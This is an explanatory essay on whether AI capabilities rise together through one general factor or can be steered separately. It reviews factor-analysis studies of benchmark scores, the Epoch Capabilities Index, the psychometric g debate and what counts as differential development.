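# Can AI progress be steered toward chosen capabilities, or does it follow one general ability?

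## The claims in dispute

General-purpose AI models can perform many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry or law, and solving mathematics problems, whereas a narrow AI system does one thing, such as playing chess or ranking search results. General-purpose models have tended to improve at many tasks at once. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of Google's Gemini 3, which was released with a table of nineteen assorted tests on which it had the best score to date.

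There are two broad explanations for why AI abilities improve together. One is that models have a single underlying ability, which developers can only raise or leave alone. If so, a model that gets better at medical research also gets better at designing pathogens at about the same time. The other is that the abilities are separate, each the product of its own data, money and effort, and they improve together because developers work on all of them. In that case, a company, government or charity might be able to influence which comes first.

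### Capabilities and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level scientific reasoning, FrontierMath tests mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified tests programming.

A capability is harder to define. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats, a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". "Reliably" excludes lucky answers, and "tried" allows for a system that could have passed a test but failed it, for example because of a clumsy prompt. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives a definition that is easier to apply, in which a capability is a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share a background condition, a type of task, a way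 of solving it and a form of answer. A benchmark mixes many such groups, so its score is a noisy average and need not correspond to any one capability. Algebra and geometry can count as one capability or two under this definition, so whether a model's abilities are "separate" depends a little on how finely one divides them.

Test scores are also an imperfect guide to what a model does outside the test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries, describes an "evaluation gap" between a model's results before release and its usefulness or risk afterwards. It also calls capabilities "jagged" because, on evidence up to December 2025, leading systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image.

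### How developers make a model

The main ingredients of an AI model are data, skilled labour and compute, which means the specialised chips that do the calculations and the infrastructure that runs them. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm measures the errors in the network's outputs and adjusts the weights to make such errors less likely, without anyone writing rules for the separate tasks.

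Developers train models in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of varied examples through the network. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text taken largely from the internet. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model with a broad range of information.

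Post-training then refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on a chosen dataset, for example a large collection of radiological images, to improve performance in that domain. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. The reward can depend on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, on an objective check, such as whether a proof is correct. Training with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering. These reasoning systems use more compute per question and have made their clearest gains in mathematics, coding and science.

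For most of the past decade, AI progress came from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since the start of 2025 it has come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. This matters to the dispute because post-training seems to give developers several controls over what a model learns, while pre-training seems to give them only one. In post-training, developers have to decide which problems to collect and which answers to reward. The gains may still spread beyond the capabilities they chose. For example, a model trained on mathematics may also get better at law.

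### Two possible worlds

Epoch AI frames the disagreement as a choice between two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only increase that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model can have many abilities, and developers must do completely unrelated work to improve each one. They do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things. Below, the single-ability view is the claim that the world is deep, and the separate-abilities view is the claim that it is contingent.

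The history of AI includes episodes that seem to fit each view. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was better at Go than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained almost entirely to predict the next token of fairly uncurated web text began to beat specialised models at one language task after another, even though their developers had not targeted those tasks and the text did not focus on them.

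These examples are suggestive but don't settle the dispute. AlphaGo took board positions as input and gave moves as output, so it could not show ability at anything else. It demonstrates that a narrow system can reach a very high level, but not that the abilities inside a general-purpose model are separate. The language models were trained on text that already contained translations, summaries, and questions with answers, so their breadth could have come from one deep ability or from practice at very many things.

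Current test results don't settle the question either. Scores on coding, mathematics and vision would all rise if a developer raised one general ability, as in the deep world, or if it paid for training data in each area, as in the contingent world. In both cases, a newer model from a well-funded company would beat an older one on nearly every test. Epoch AI concludes that benchmark scores look the same in both worlds "to a first approximation".

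The post leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because its principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a table of scores, shows a faint secondary pattern that tracks Anthropic's Claude models. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which they would have little need for if every improvement spread to other capabilities by itself. The post concedes that even this evidence is weak, because developers might be buying specialised data and finding that its effects spread widely.

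The two worlds also lead to different forecasts. General improvement can continue in either, but in the contingent world it continues only while growth and investment let developers pay for the gains on each benchmark separately, with little help from generalisation. In the deep world, a gain in one area also improves performance in the others.

### Three questions

Arguments about steering AI often slide between a statistical question, a causal one and a practical one.

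The statistical question is whether scores move together. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out the two extreme answers as models that one can fit to data. In the modular one, each benchmark measures an ability of its own:

$$y_{ikj} = \lambda_{kj} f_{ik} + \epsilon_{ikj}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(f_{ik}, f_{ik'}) = 0 \text{ for } k \neq k'$$

Here $y_{ikj}$ is the result of AI model $i$ on item $j$ of benchmark $k$. The term $f_{ik}$ is the model's ability on that benchmark, $\lambda_{kj}$ is how strongly the item depends on that ability, and $\epsilon_{ikj}$ is the part of the result that the ability doesn't explain. Because the covariance is zero, a model's ability on one benchmark doesn't help predict its ability on another. The opposite extreme replaces each model's separate $f_{ik}$ with one quantity $g_i$ that is the same for every benchmark. This quantity is a general factor, a statistical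 measure that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores.

Benchmark scores refute the modular model, the claim that abilities do not vary together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), for instance, analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. This finding is compatible with the separate-abilities view, the claim that each ability needs separate work. On that view, abilities should still vary together because the same companies work on all of them. The same paper raises another possible explanation, that many of the benchmarks measure much the same thing.

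The causal question is whether work on one ability raises others. Answering it requires an intervention, such as training a model on one kind of task and comparing its performance on another kind with that of a similar model that did not have the training. The answer will probably be a matter of degree. Suppose training on coding data raises a model's coding score by ten points. A ten-point rise in its mathematics score would fit the single-ability view, and no change would fit the separate-abilities view. A rise of three or four points would fit neither view in its pure form. Epoch AI itself assumes some generalisation across tasks.

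The practical question is whether anyone can change the order in which capabilities arrive, and by how much. Answering the causal question does not settle this, because steering may be impossible even if abilities are separate, and possible even if they are not.

AI abilities might be separate and still be hard to steer. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now, because physical constraints and economic incentives leave little choice. Barnett and his colleagues have an interest in this conclusion, since their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs. Their argument does not depend on a single general ability. Suppose coding and protein design require unrelated work, and customers will pay far more for coding. Every developer then has a reason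 to work on coding first, and one that declines loses business to a competitor. Barnett and his colleagues accept that bans and regulation can delay a technology, but not that they can prevent one that gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage.

Cosmos Institute has replied to their essay section by section, arguing that societies have steered technology before. A more specific weakness in the essay's argument is that a shared market determines the order of development only among things the market pays for. In *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Burga and Hwang give examples of uses with little commercial incentive, such as automated replication of scientific studies and research into treatments that nobody can patent. Few companies are competing to develop these uses, so an outside funder might bring them about much sooner.

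Even if one general ability determines a model's scores on every test, funders could still decide which applications come first. A model that can find flaws in software won't repair a hospital's computers until someone connects it to the code, builds the surrounding tools, and persuades the hospital to install the result. *AI tools for existential security*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI's effects, makes two suggestions that don't require the underlying abilities to be separate. One is to prepare important applications in advance, so that people can use them "as soon as the underlying capabilities are there". The other is to win over the people who allocate compute, so that crucial applications are among the first to receive large amounts of automated research.

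An application is not quite a capability of the model, but it can reasonably be called a capability of the system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines models with an interface and other software. Someone who can choose only among systems still has influence, though less than someone who can choose what the models themselves learn.

### What counts as steering

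Steering means changing which of two capabilities arrives first, or how far apart they arrive, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose capabilities $A$ and $B$ would arrive on dates $t_A$ and $t_B$ without an intervention, and on dates $t'_A$ and $t'_B$ with it. The lead time of $A$ over $B$ is $t_B - t_A$ without the intervention and $t'_B - t'_A$ with it. The intervention steers progress if these lead times differ, and it reverses the order of arrival if they have opposite signs.

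Differential development is the policy of steering progress to speed up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. As a made-up example, suppose that AI able to break into critical infrastructure is two years away, and AI able to repair the same weaknesses is three years away. Attackers would then have a one-year head start. Developing the repair capability six months sooner would halve that lead, and developing it eighteen months sooner would put defenders six months ahead. Delaying the attacking capability by the same amounts would have the same effect on the gap. But according to Forethought, one actor can often speed up a beneficial application alone, while delaying a dangerous capability may need consensus.

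Slowing all progress is different from steering it. A two-year pause on everything, of the kind some people called for after GPT-4, would move the dates in the example to four and five years away and leave the attackers' head start at one year. If all AI research instead ran at half speed, the dates would become four and six years away, and the head start would double. But every other gap would double too, so the slowdown would not favour one capability over another. A claim to have steered progress should therefore be based on the change in lead time beyond what a change in the general pace would produce.

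Restricting access to a finished model differs from steering because it changes who can use a capability that already exists. Fist and colleagues discuss US export controls as a way to deny other countries advanced AI. These controls give the United States a lead over other countries, but they don't determine which capabilities develop first. Fist and colleagues think this lead is temporary and will be wasted unless the United States uses the time to steer AI progress.

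The hard part of the definition is the comparison with what would otherwise have happened, because nobody can observe it. If a funder pays for a dataset and the capability then appears, it might have appeared just as soon without the funding. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and Barnett and colleagues use the case to argue that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. If Hall had done something else that year, the process would still have been discovered in 1886. This shows that one inventor was dispensable, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a whole field losing or gaining its funding. On the other side, Fist and colleagues cite Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that helped to produce a COVID vaccine in nine months, by their account more than ten times the normal speed. It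 is difficult to explain such a large difference as something that would have happened anyway, although research policy does not typically operate in an emergency on that scale.

The stakes depend on how much the capabilities that arrive early affect those that arrive later. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* argues that early changes can affect how later ones play out by altering who holds power and which tools are available. If so, a lead of a few months might matter a lot in some cases, though in others it might end before anyone had used it.

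Finally, deciding when a capability has "arrived" requires a measure and a threshold. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that scoring six out of ten instead of four does not make someone 50% better at mathematics, and that a small increase in a benchmark score can correspond to a large increase in capability, or the reverse. Two people who agree about every score could still date a capability's arrival a year apart because they chose different pass marks.

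## How strongly benchmark scores move together

To test whether scores move together, researchers start with a table that has one row for each AI model and one column for each benchmark. They measure how closely each pair of columns is related, look for a few quantities that summarise those relationships, and decide how many of those quantities are larger than chance would produce.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

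A score of 40% can be excellent on one benchmark and terrible on another, so the researcher first puts the columns on a common scale. This means subtracting the column's average from each score and dividing by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Every benchmark then has an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. If $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised score on benchmark $j$, the correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$ across $n$ models is

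$$r_{jk} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{ij}\, z_{ik}$$

A model that is well above average on both benchmarks, or well below average on both, adds a large positive number to this sum. The correlation is therefore close to 1 when the same models do well on both, and close to 0 when a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. A common variant, the Spearman or rank correlation, replaces each score with the model's rank. This suits benchmarks because scores bunch near 0% and 100%.

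The correlations between all the pairs form a square grid, the correlation matrix. Suppose that a maths test, a coding test and a law test all correlate with one another at 0.73:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.73 & 0.73 \\ 0.73 & 1 & 0.73 \\ 0.73 & 0.73 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, and the variance it captures is the correlation matrix's largest eigenvalue. Every pair of tests has the same correlation, so the tests get equal weights and this eigenvalue is the sum of any row, 1 + 2 × 0.73 = 2.46. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the total is 3 and the first component captures 2.46/3, or 82%, of it. The other two eigenvalues are 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, or 9% of the variance each. If the tests were uncorrelated, all three eigenvalues would be 1 and each component would capture a third of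 the variance.

If $p$ tests all correlate with each other at $r$, the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is $1 + (p-1)r$. For twelve tests correlating at 0.73, that is 9.03, or 75% of the variance. When the correlations differ from pair to pair, using their average in the formula gives a lower bound on the first eigenvalue. So a finding that one component captures three quarters of the variance is largely the average correlation in another form, and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

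The percentage also describes only differences among the models in the table. If every model scores zero on a test, the test has no variance and drops out of the analysis, even if the ability it measures is important.

Factor analysis, a close relative of this method, uses the general-factor model introduced above, in which model $i$'s standardised score on test $j$ is $\lambda_j g_i$ plus a part peculiar to the test. Here $\lambda_j$ is the test's loading, and two tests that share only the general factor correlate at the product of their loadings. In the example, each loading must be $\sqrt{0.73}$, or about 0.85, and the factor accounts for 73% of the variance. The first principal component captured 82% because it also includes some of the variance peculiar to each test, so percentages from the two methods are not quite comparable.

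### How many factors to keep

Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, since some columns will correlate by chance. Parallel analysis allows for this by generating many random tables the same size as the real one and keeping only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed the corresponding random ones. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses the common cut-off, the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues. In the three-test example, the first eigenvalue, 2.46, would easily pass for any reasonable number of models. The second, 0.27, is below the value of about 1 that random data would give, so parallel analysis keeps one factor.

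Parallel analysis can miss real structure. Suppose two maths tests correlate at 0.9, two law tests also correlate at 0.9, and each maths test correlates with each law test at 0.6. The average correlation is 0.70, much as before. The first eigenvalue is 3.1, or about 78% of the variance. The second is 0.7, or 17.5% of the variance, and reflects the difference between maths and law: a model that is unusually good at maths for its overall level does well on both maths tests. We built this difference into the example, but parallel analysis discards it because 0.7 is smaller than the second eigenvalue random data would give. Keeping only one factor therefore shows that one dimension dominates, but doesn't rule out others.

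### Three early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that the abilities of language models "are not monolithic". They analysed the scores of 29 models, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks from the HELM benchmark. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose three factors using the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and interpreted them as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%).

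The finding of three factors is not very secure. The fit was poor by the usual standards, which Burnell and colleagues attribute to the small sample. However, a Bayesian method that works better with small samples gave nearly the same grouping. The language-modelling factor has an obvious explanation. Its tasks mostly measure how well a model predicts the next token of ordinary text, and instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) tends to make it worse at this. The smallest GPT-3 model in the study and its instruction-tuned counterpart had similar scores for comprehension and reasoning, but on language modelling the tuned model scored −4.00 and the untuned model −0.51.

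*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample and found something closer to a single ability. Its data came from a public repository and covered 591 models and 12 tests after near-copies of the same models were removed. All correlations between the tests were positive, averaging 0.73. The tests were meant to measure four abilities: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading, and knowledge of particular subjects. However, a statistical model that placed those four abilities under one general factor produced negative variances, which are impossible, and parallel analysis indicated a single dimension.

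However, a single factor did not fit the data well either. Ilić and Gignac used a model with a general factor that affects all twelve tests and a weaker one that affects only the reading and knowledge tests. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. By the formula above, the first principal component of the same table must capture at least 75%. The general factor's share is smaller because the model assigns some of the variance to the reading and knowledge factor and some to the individual tests.

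These figures are higher than those for people, whose scores on cognitive tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, with a general factor accounting for 40 to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the difference is partly because language models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes their scores more reliable. The narrow range of tests probably also raised the correlations. Nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, a battery of multiple-choice questions, and none tested spatial ability. But the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the narrow range is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

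The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two groups of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. The groups had 51 and 41 questions, and the average scores were 33% and 31%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give with four options. It seems more likely that the scores are poor measurements than that models have two unrelated abilities in elementary mathematics, which is a reason not to read too much into any single pair.

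In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 base models (models without instruction tuning). The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first component was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks and captured nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, the third mainly programming, and the three together captured about 97%. Programming may have stood out partly because the sample included models such as StarCoder, which its developers had trained specifically on code.

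### Why the same kind of data gave one factor or three

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers described their results, because the same table of scores can be accurately described as having three factors or one dominant general factor. Burnell and colleagues' table has 27 tasks with an average correlation of 0.56, so its first principal component must capture at least 58% of the variance. They didn't report it as a general factor because they rotated their solution. Rotation lines up each axis with a group of related tasks, which makes the factors easier to name but divides the shared variance among them. What the tasks have in common then shows up as correlations between the factors, such as the 0.51 correlation they found between comprehension and reasoning. Ruan and colleagues left their first component unrotated, so it captured as much of the variance as possible, and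 the later components captured what was left.

The rule for deciding how many factors to keep also affects the result. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, and Ilić and Gignac used parallel analysis. But even parallel analysis does not always give one factor. Kearns (2026) analysed raw scores in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and parallel analysis suggested five factors. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, which the paper describes as consistent with a general ability, but up to three components pass the parallel-analysis threshold in the same dataset. The paper uses three dimensions in its main experiments.

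The number of tests affects how easily a further factor can pass the comparison with random data. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the first eigenvalue is at least 9 of the 12 units of variance, so the other eleven share at most 3. To pass, the second factor would have to account for more than a third of that remainder. With 27 tasks and a lower average correlation, up to 11 units remain, which leaves much more room for a second or third factor. Short lists of strongly related benchmarks will therefore tend to produce a single factor under this rule, even if a longer list would show more.

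An analysis can only find abilities that its tests measure. The other two studies had no tests of raw next-token prediction, so they could not have found a language-modelling factor like the one in HELM. Ruan and colleagues say that this type of analysis depends heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

Together, the early studies support one strong factor shared across benchmarks, along with some weaker ones. They don't establish how many weaker factors there are, and I doubt the number would be the same across different sets of tests.

 

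### Recent results

Newer models show the same strong agreement. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a public leaderboard, and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so each shared more than half of its variance with it (0.76² ≈ 0.58). Parallel analysis kept no other factor, and with only ten tests, the remaining 25% of the variance left little room for a second one to pass.

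The same paper compares standard benchmarks with three psychological tests it adapted for AI models: visual pattern puzzles, a search task that requires keeping track of which boxes are empty, and a card-sorting game with changing rules. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. But scores on the image version of the pattern puzzles had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09). Ten models are too few to put much weight on either figure, but the contrast suggests that agreement among popular benchmarks could overstate agreement among abilities in general.

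Epoch AI has made a simpler comparison, without factor analysis. It took 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and calculated the rank correlation for each pair. The median was 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The data page gives these two figures in both orders, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* confirms that 0.79 is the one for the same category.)

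The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is small, so a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

Some of the individual correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only five models. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance. The median over 105 pairs is less uncertain than any single correlation, but the pairs share many of the same models, so they are not 105 independent measurements. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations.

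Other studies from 2026 report similar or higher figures. Zhu found an average rank correlation of 0.79, and Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component explains 90% of the variance.

### Putting every model on one scale

Principal component analysis works best on a complete table, and benchmark tables have many gaps. Nobody runs the newest models on every old test, or old models on tests they would fail completely. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can compare models that have not been run on the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employs two of its five authors, but the index belongs to Epoch AI.

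The method gives each model one number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for its slope. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it 12%. If the slope is 4, the same two models should score 98% and 2%. Benchmarks with steep slopes therefore go from nearly impossible to nearly solved over a small range of capability.

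Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit can place two models relative to each other even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as each shares some benchmarks with a third model.

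The units are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published ECI, Epoch AI rescales the results to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. A ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but a model with an ECI of 150 is not "15% more capable" than one with 130. The current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores.

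The formula assumes that benchmarks rank models in the same order, apart from noise. If one model has a higher $C_m$ than another, its expected score is higher on every benchmark with a positive slope. The method would produce a single number for each model whatever the data looked like, so the existence of the ECI is not evidence of a general factor. The evidence is how well the formula fits. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

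Ho and colleagues also compared their capability numbers with the time horizon, a measure based on how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. The capability numbers accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Combining many tests evidently captures something that carries over to other tasks, though it may do so partly by averaging out the noise in each test.

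Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that one number can fully describe a model, though they write that this is "of course not the case". A single number cannot show that one model is better at coding and another at understanding images. They found signs of such differences in the errors of their fit. Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench. They call this weak evidence that the two developers have different priorities. Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

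The number also depends on which tests exist. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The fit also uses each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would give it about twice the weight, even though the questions and the models' answers would be the same.

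## Why scores that move together may still have separate causes

A strong general factor shows that the same models do well on most tests, but it does not reveal why.

### Where a general factor could come from

Scores may move together because a model has a single ability behind them, as in the deep world, or because some developers have large enough budgets to improve every ability at once, as in the contingent world.

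Shared inputs could also make scores move together without a single underlying ability. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Suppose a model learns law from legal documents and chemistry from chemistry papers, and neither subject helps with the other. If a developer used ten times the compute to train a bigger model for longer on all of this text, the extra compute would improve both subjects. But if the developer left out the chemistry papers, the model would get worse at chemistry and no worse at law.

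The choice of tests can also strengthen a factor, or even create one. Krakauer notes that benchmark designers know what current models can do, and that laboratories optimise their models for the benchmarks they know. If researchers wrote twenty tests and newer models did better on only ten, the other ten might look uninteresting or broken. Laboratories might then stop reporting them, leaving a leaderboard with only the ten that track progress. An analysis of that leaderboard would find a strong general factor, although half of the original tests were unrelated to it. Leaked questions could have a similar effect, because a developer whose training data happened to contain the answers to many benchmarks would get higher scores on all of them.

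Several of these explanations are probably true at once, but they have different implications for steering. If the factor comes from shared text or from budgets, a developer can separate two abilities by changing the data or the spending. If it comes from the choice of tests, a strong factor is weak evidence about abilities that no popular benchmark covers.

### An illustration with five models

Different causes can produce identical scores, as a made-up example shows. Four developers each build a model with three skills, and the models differ only in the total effort, $E$, that went into them. In the first case, one ability drives all three skills, so each skill scores $E/3$ however the developer divides the effort. In the second case, the skills are separate, and each scores the effort spent on it. If each developer splits the effort equally across the skills, every skill scores $E/3$ in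 both cases. A fifth developer spends 6 units, all on skill one, and the model scores 2 on every skill in the first case, but 6, 0 and 0 in the second.

| Model | Total effort | Scores if one ability drives all skills | Scores if skills are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, split equally | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| B | 2, split equally | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| C | 3, split equally | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
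| D | 4, split equally | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |
| E | 6, all on skill one | 2, 2, 2 | 6, 0, 0 |

For models A to D, the two cases give the same table. Every correlation is 1, and the first principal component captures all of the variance, even where the skills are unrelated. No statistical method could distinguish the two cases using these four models, or even a thousand more with equally divided effort. Adding the fifth model distinguishes them, because if the skills are separate, the correlation between skills one and two changes from 1 to about −0.59.

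There are also cases in between. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be the effort on each skill, and let $t$ be the share of any effort that spills over to each of the other two skills. The score on skill one is then

$$s_1 = (1-2t)\,e_1 + t\,e_2 + t\,e_3$$

and the other two scores follow the same pattern. Setting $t = 0$ gives separate skills, and $t = 1/3$ gives one ability. If $t = 1/6$, the fifth model scores 4, 1 and 1. But when a developer splits effort equally, every score is $E/3$ whatever the value of $t$, so the first four models contain no information about how much one skill helps another.

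Developers don't divide their effort exactly equally among skills, and scores contain noise, so real score tables contain some information about whether the scores have separate causes. That information is hard to extract because developers rarely publish how much effort they spent on each skill. A specialised model also tends to differ from a general one in size and design as well as training data, so the causal question needs an experiment.

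### The dispute over human intelligence

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for more than a century. According to Krakauer, Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who did well on one cognitive test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying variable, $g$, or general intelligence. Spearman thought of $g$ as a kind of mental energy. Later supporters identified it with the brain's speed or efficiency, or with a particular network of brain regions.

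Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without a single cause. In his account, each test draws on a sample of many small mental components, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 independent, equally important components, and each test uses 80 of them at random. Two tests will share about 64, so their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. A factor analysis of several such tests would find a strong general factor, even though the model contains no general ability.

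In 2006 Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another alternative, mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and help each other to grow. Reading, for example, makes it easier to learn facts, and knowing facts makes it easier to read. In a simplified version with two abilities,

$$x_1 = k_1 + m\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = k_2 + m\,x_1$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the levels that the abilities reach, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the levels they would reach alone, and $m$ is how much each helps the other. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are unrelated and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at $2m/(1+m^2)$. With $m = 0.5$ this is again 0.8.

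The three mechanisms produce the same correlation but have different effects when someone improves one ability. If both scores have a single cause, raising it raises both. In the overlapping-samples example, improving ten random components of the first test improves about eight that the second test also uses, so the second score gains about 80% as much. But a teacher who knew which components each test used could improve only the 16 or so unique to the first, and the second score wouldn't change. In the mutualism example, raising $k_1$ by one point raises the first ability by 1.33 points and the second by 0.67, half as much. If coding and mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.8, training on coding data could therefore raise both equally, raise mathematics by less, or, if the data is well chosen, leave mathematics unchanged.

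$g$ is still useful despite this dispute. Krakauer cites evidence that it predicts educational attainment and job performance, and that the general factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. He distinguishes psychometric $g$, the statistical regularity, from psychological $g$, a cause inside the person. Thomson and van der Maas accept the first in a limited form and deny the second. Similarly, a consumer price index usefully summarises the prices of many goods but doesn't set any of them.

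The same distinction applies to AI. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) separate the claim that a model performs well on a wide range of tasks from the claim that a hidden property called intelligence causes that performance. Benchmark scores can support the first claim directly, while the second needs further evidence. Dhar and colleagues also argue that evaluators should drop the hidden property, using a thought experiment about robots that play handball, badminton and polo. But they assume that the three sports require incompatible changes to the robot, so the example can't show whether language models have a common ability.

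Models are easier to experiment on than people, because a developer can train many small models on a chosen mixture of text. But benchmark tables are harder to interpret than human test results, because AI models are successive versions of a product, and their developers try to make each version better than the last at most things.

### Removing the effect of size

Researchers can investigate a possible common cause by measuring it, removing the part of each score that it predicts, and looking at what remains. Ryan Kearns did this with model size in his master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on topics such as logic, dates and sarcasm. For each task he fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its parameter count, the number of weights in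 the network. He then calculated the correlations between the parts of the scores that the curves didn't predict.

The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size evidently explains some of the agreement between tasks, but three quarters of the average correlation remained. A few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

Kearns argues that the general factor in this kind of data is best explained as a proxy for scale, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. In his basic analysis, size accounts for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, which leaves about half unexplained. Parameter count is also a rough measure of what went into a model, because two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text. The correlation between scores that remains after accounting for size could come from that difference, from a general ability, or from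 duplication, since many open models are modified copies of others. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies, whereas Kearns removed only models with missing results.

A logit transformation explains why the largest factor in the thesis accounts for 72% of the shared variance in the basic analysis but only 41% in the version that allows for model size. That version also applies the transformation, which stretches out differences between scores near the top or bottom of the scale. With the transformation alone, and no allowance for size, the largest factor already accounts for 41%.

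Kearns says that his analysis can't establish causes. Even if removing the effect of model size had eliminated every correlation between scores, a single general ability could still have explained them, since size might improve scores by giving models more of that ability.

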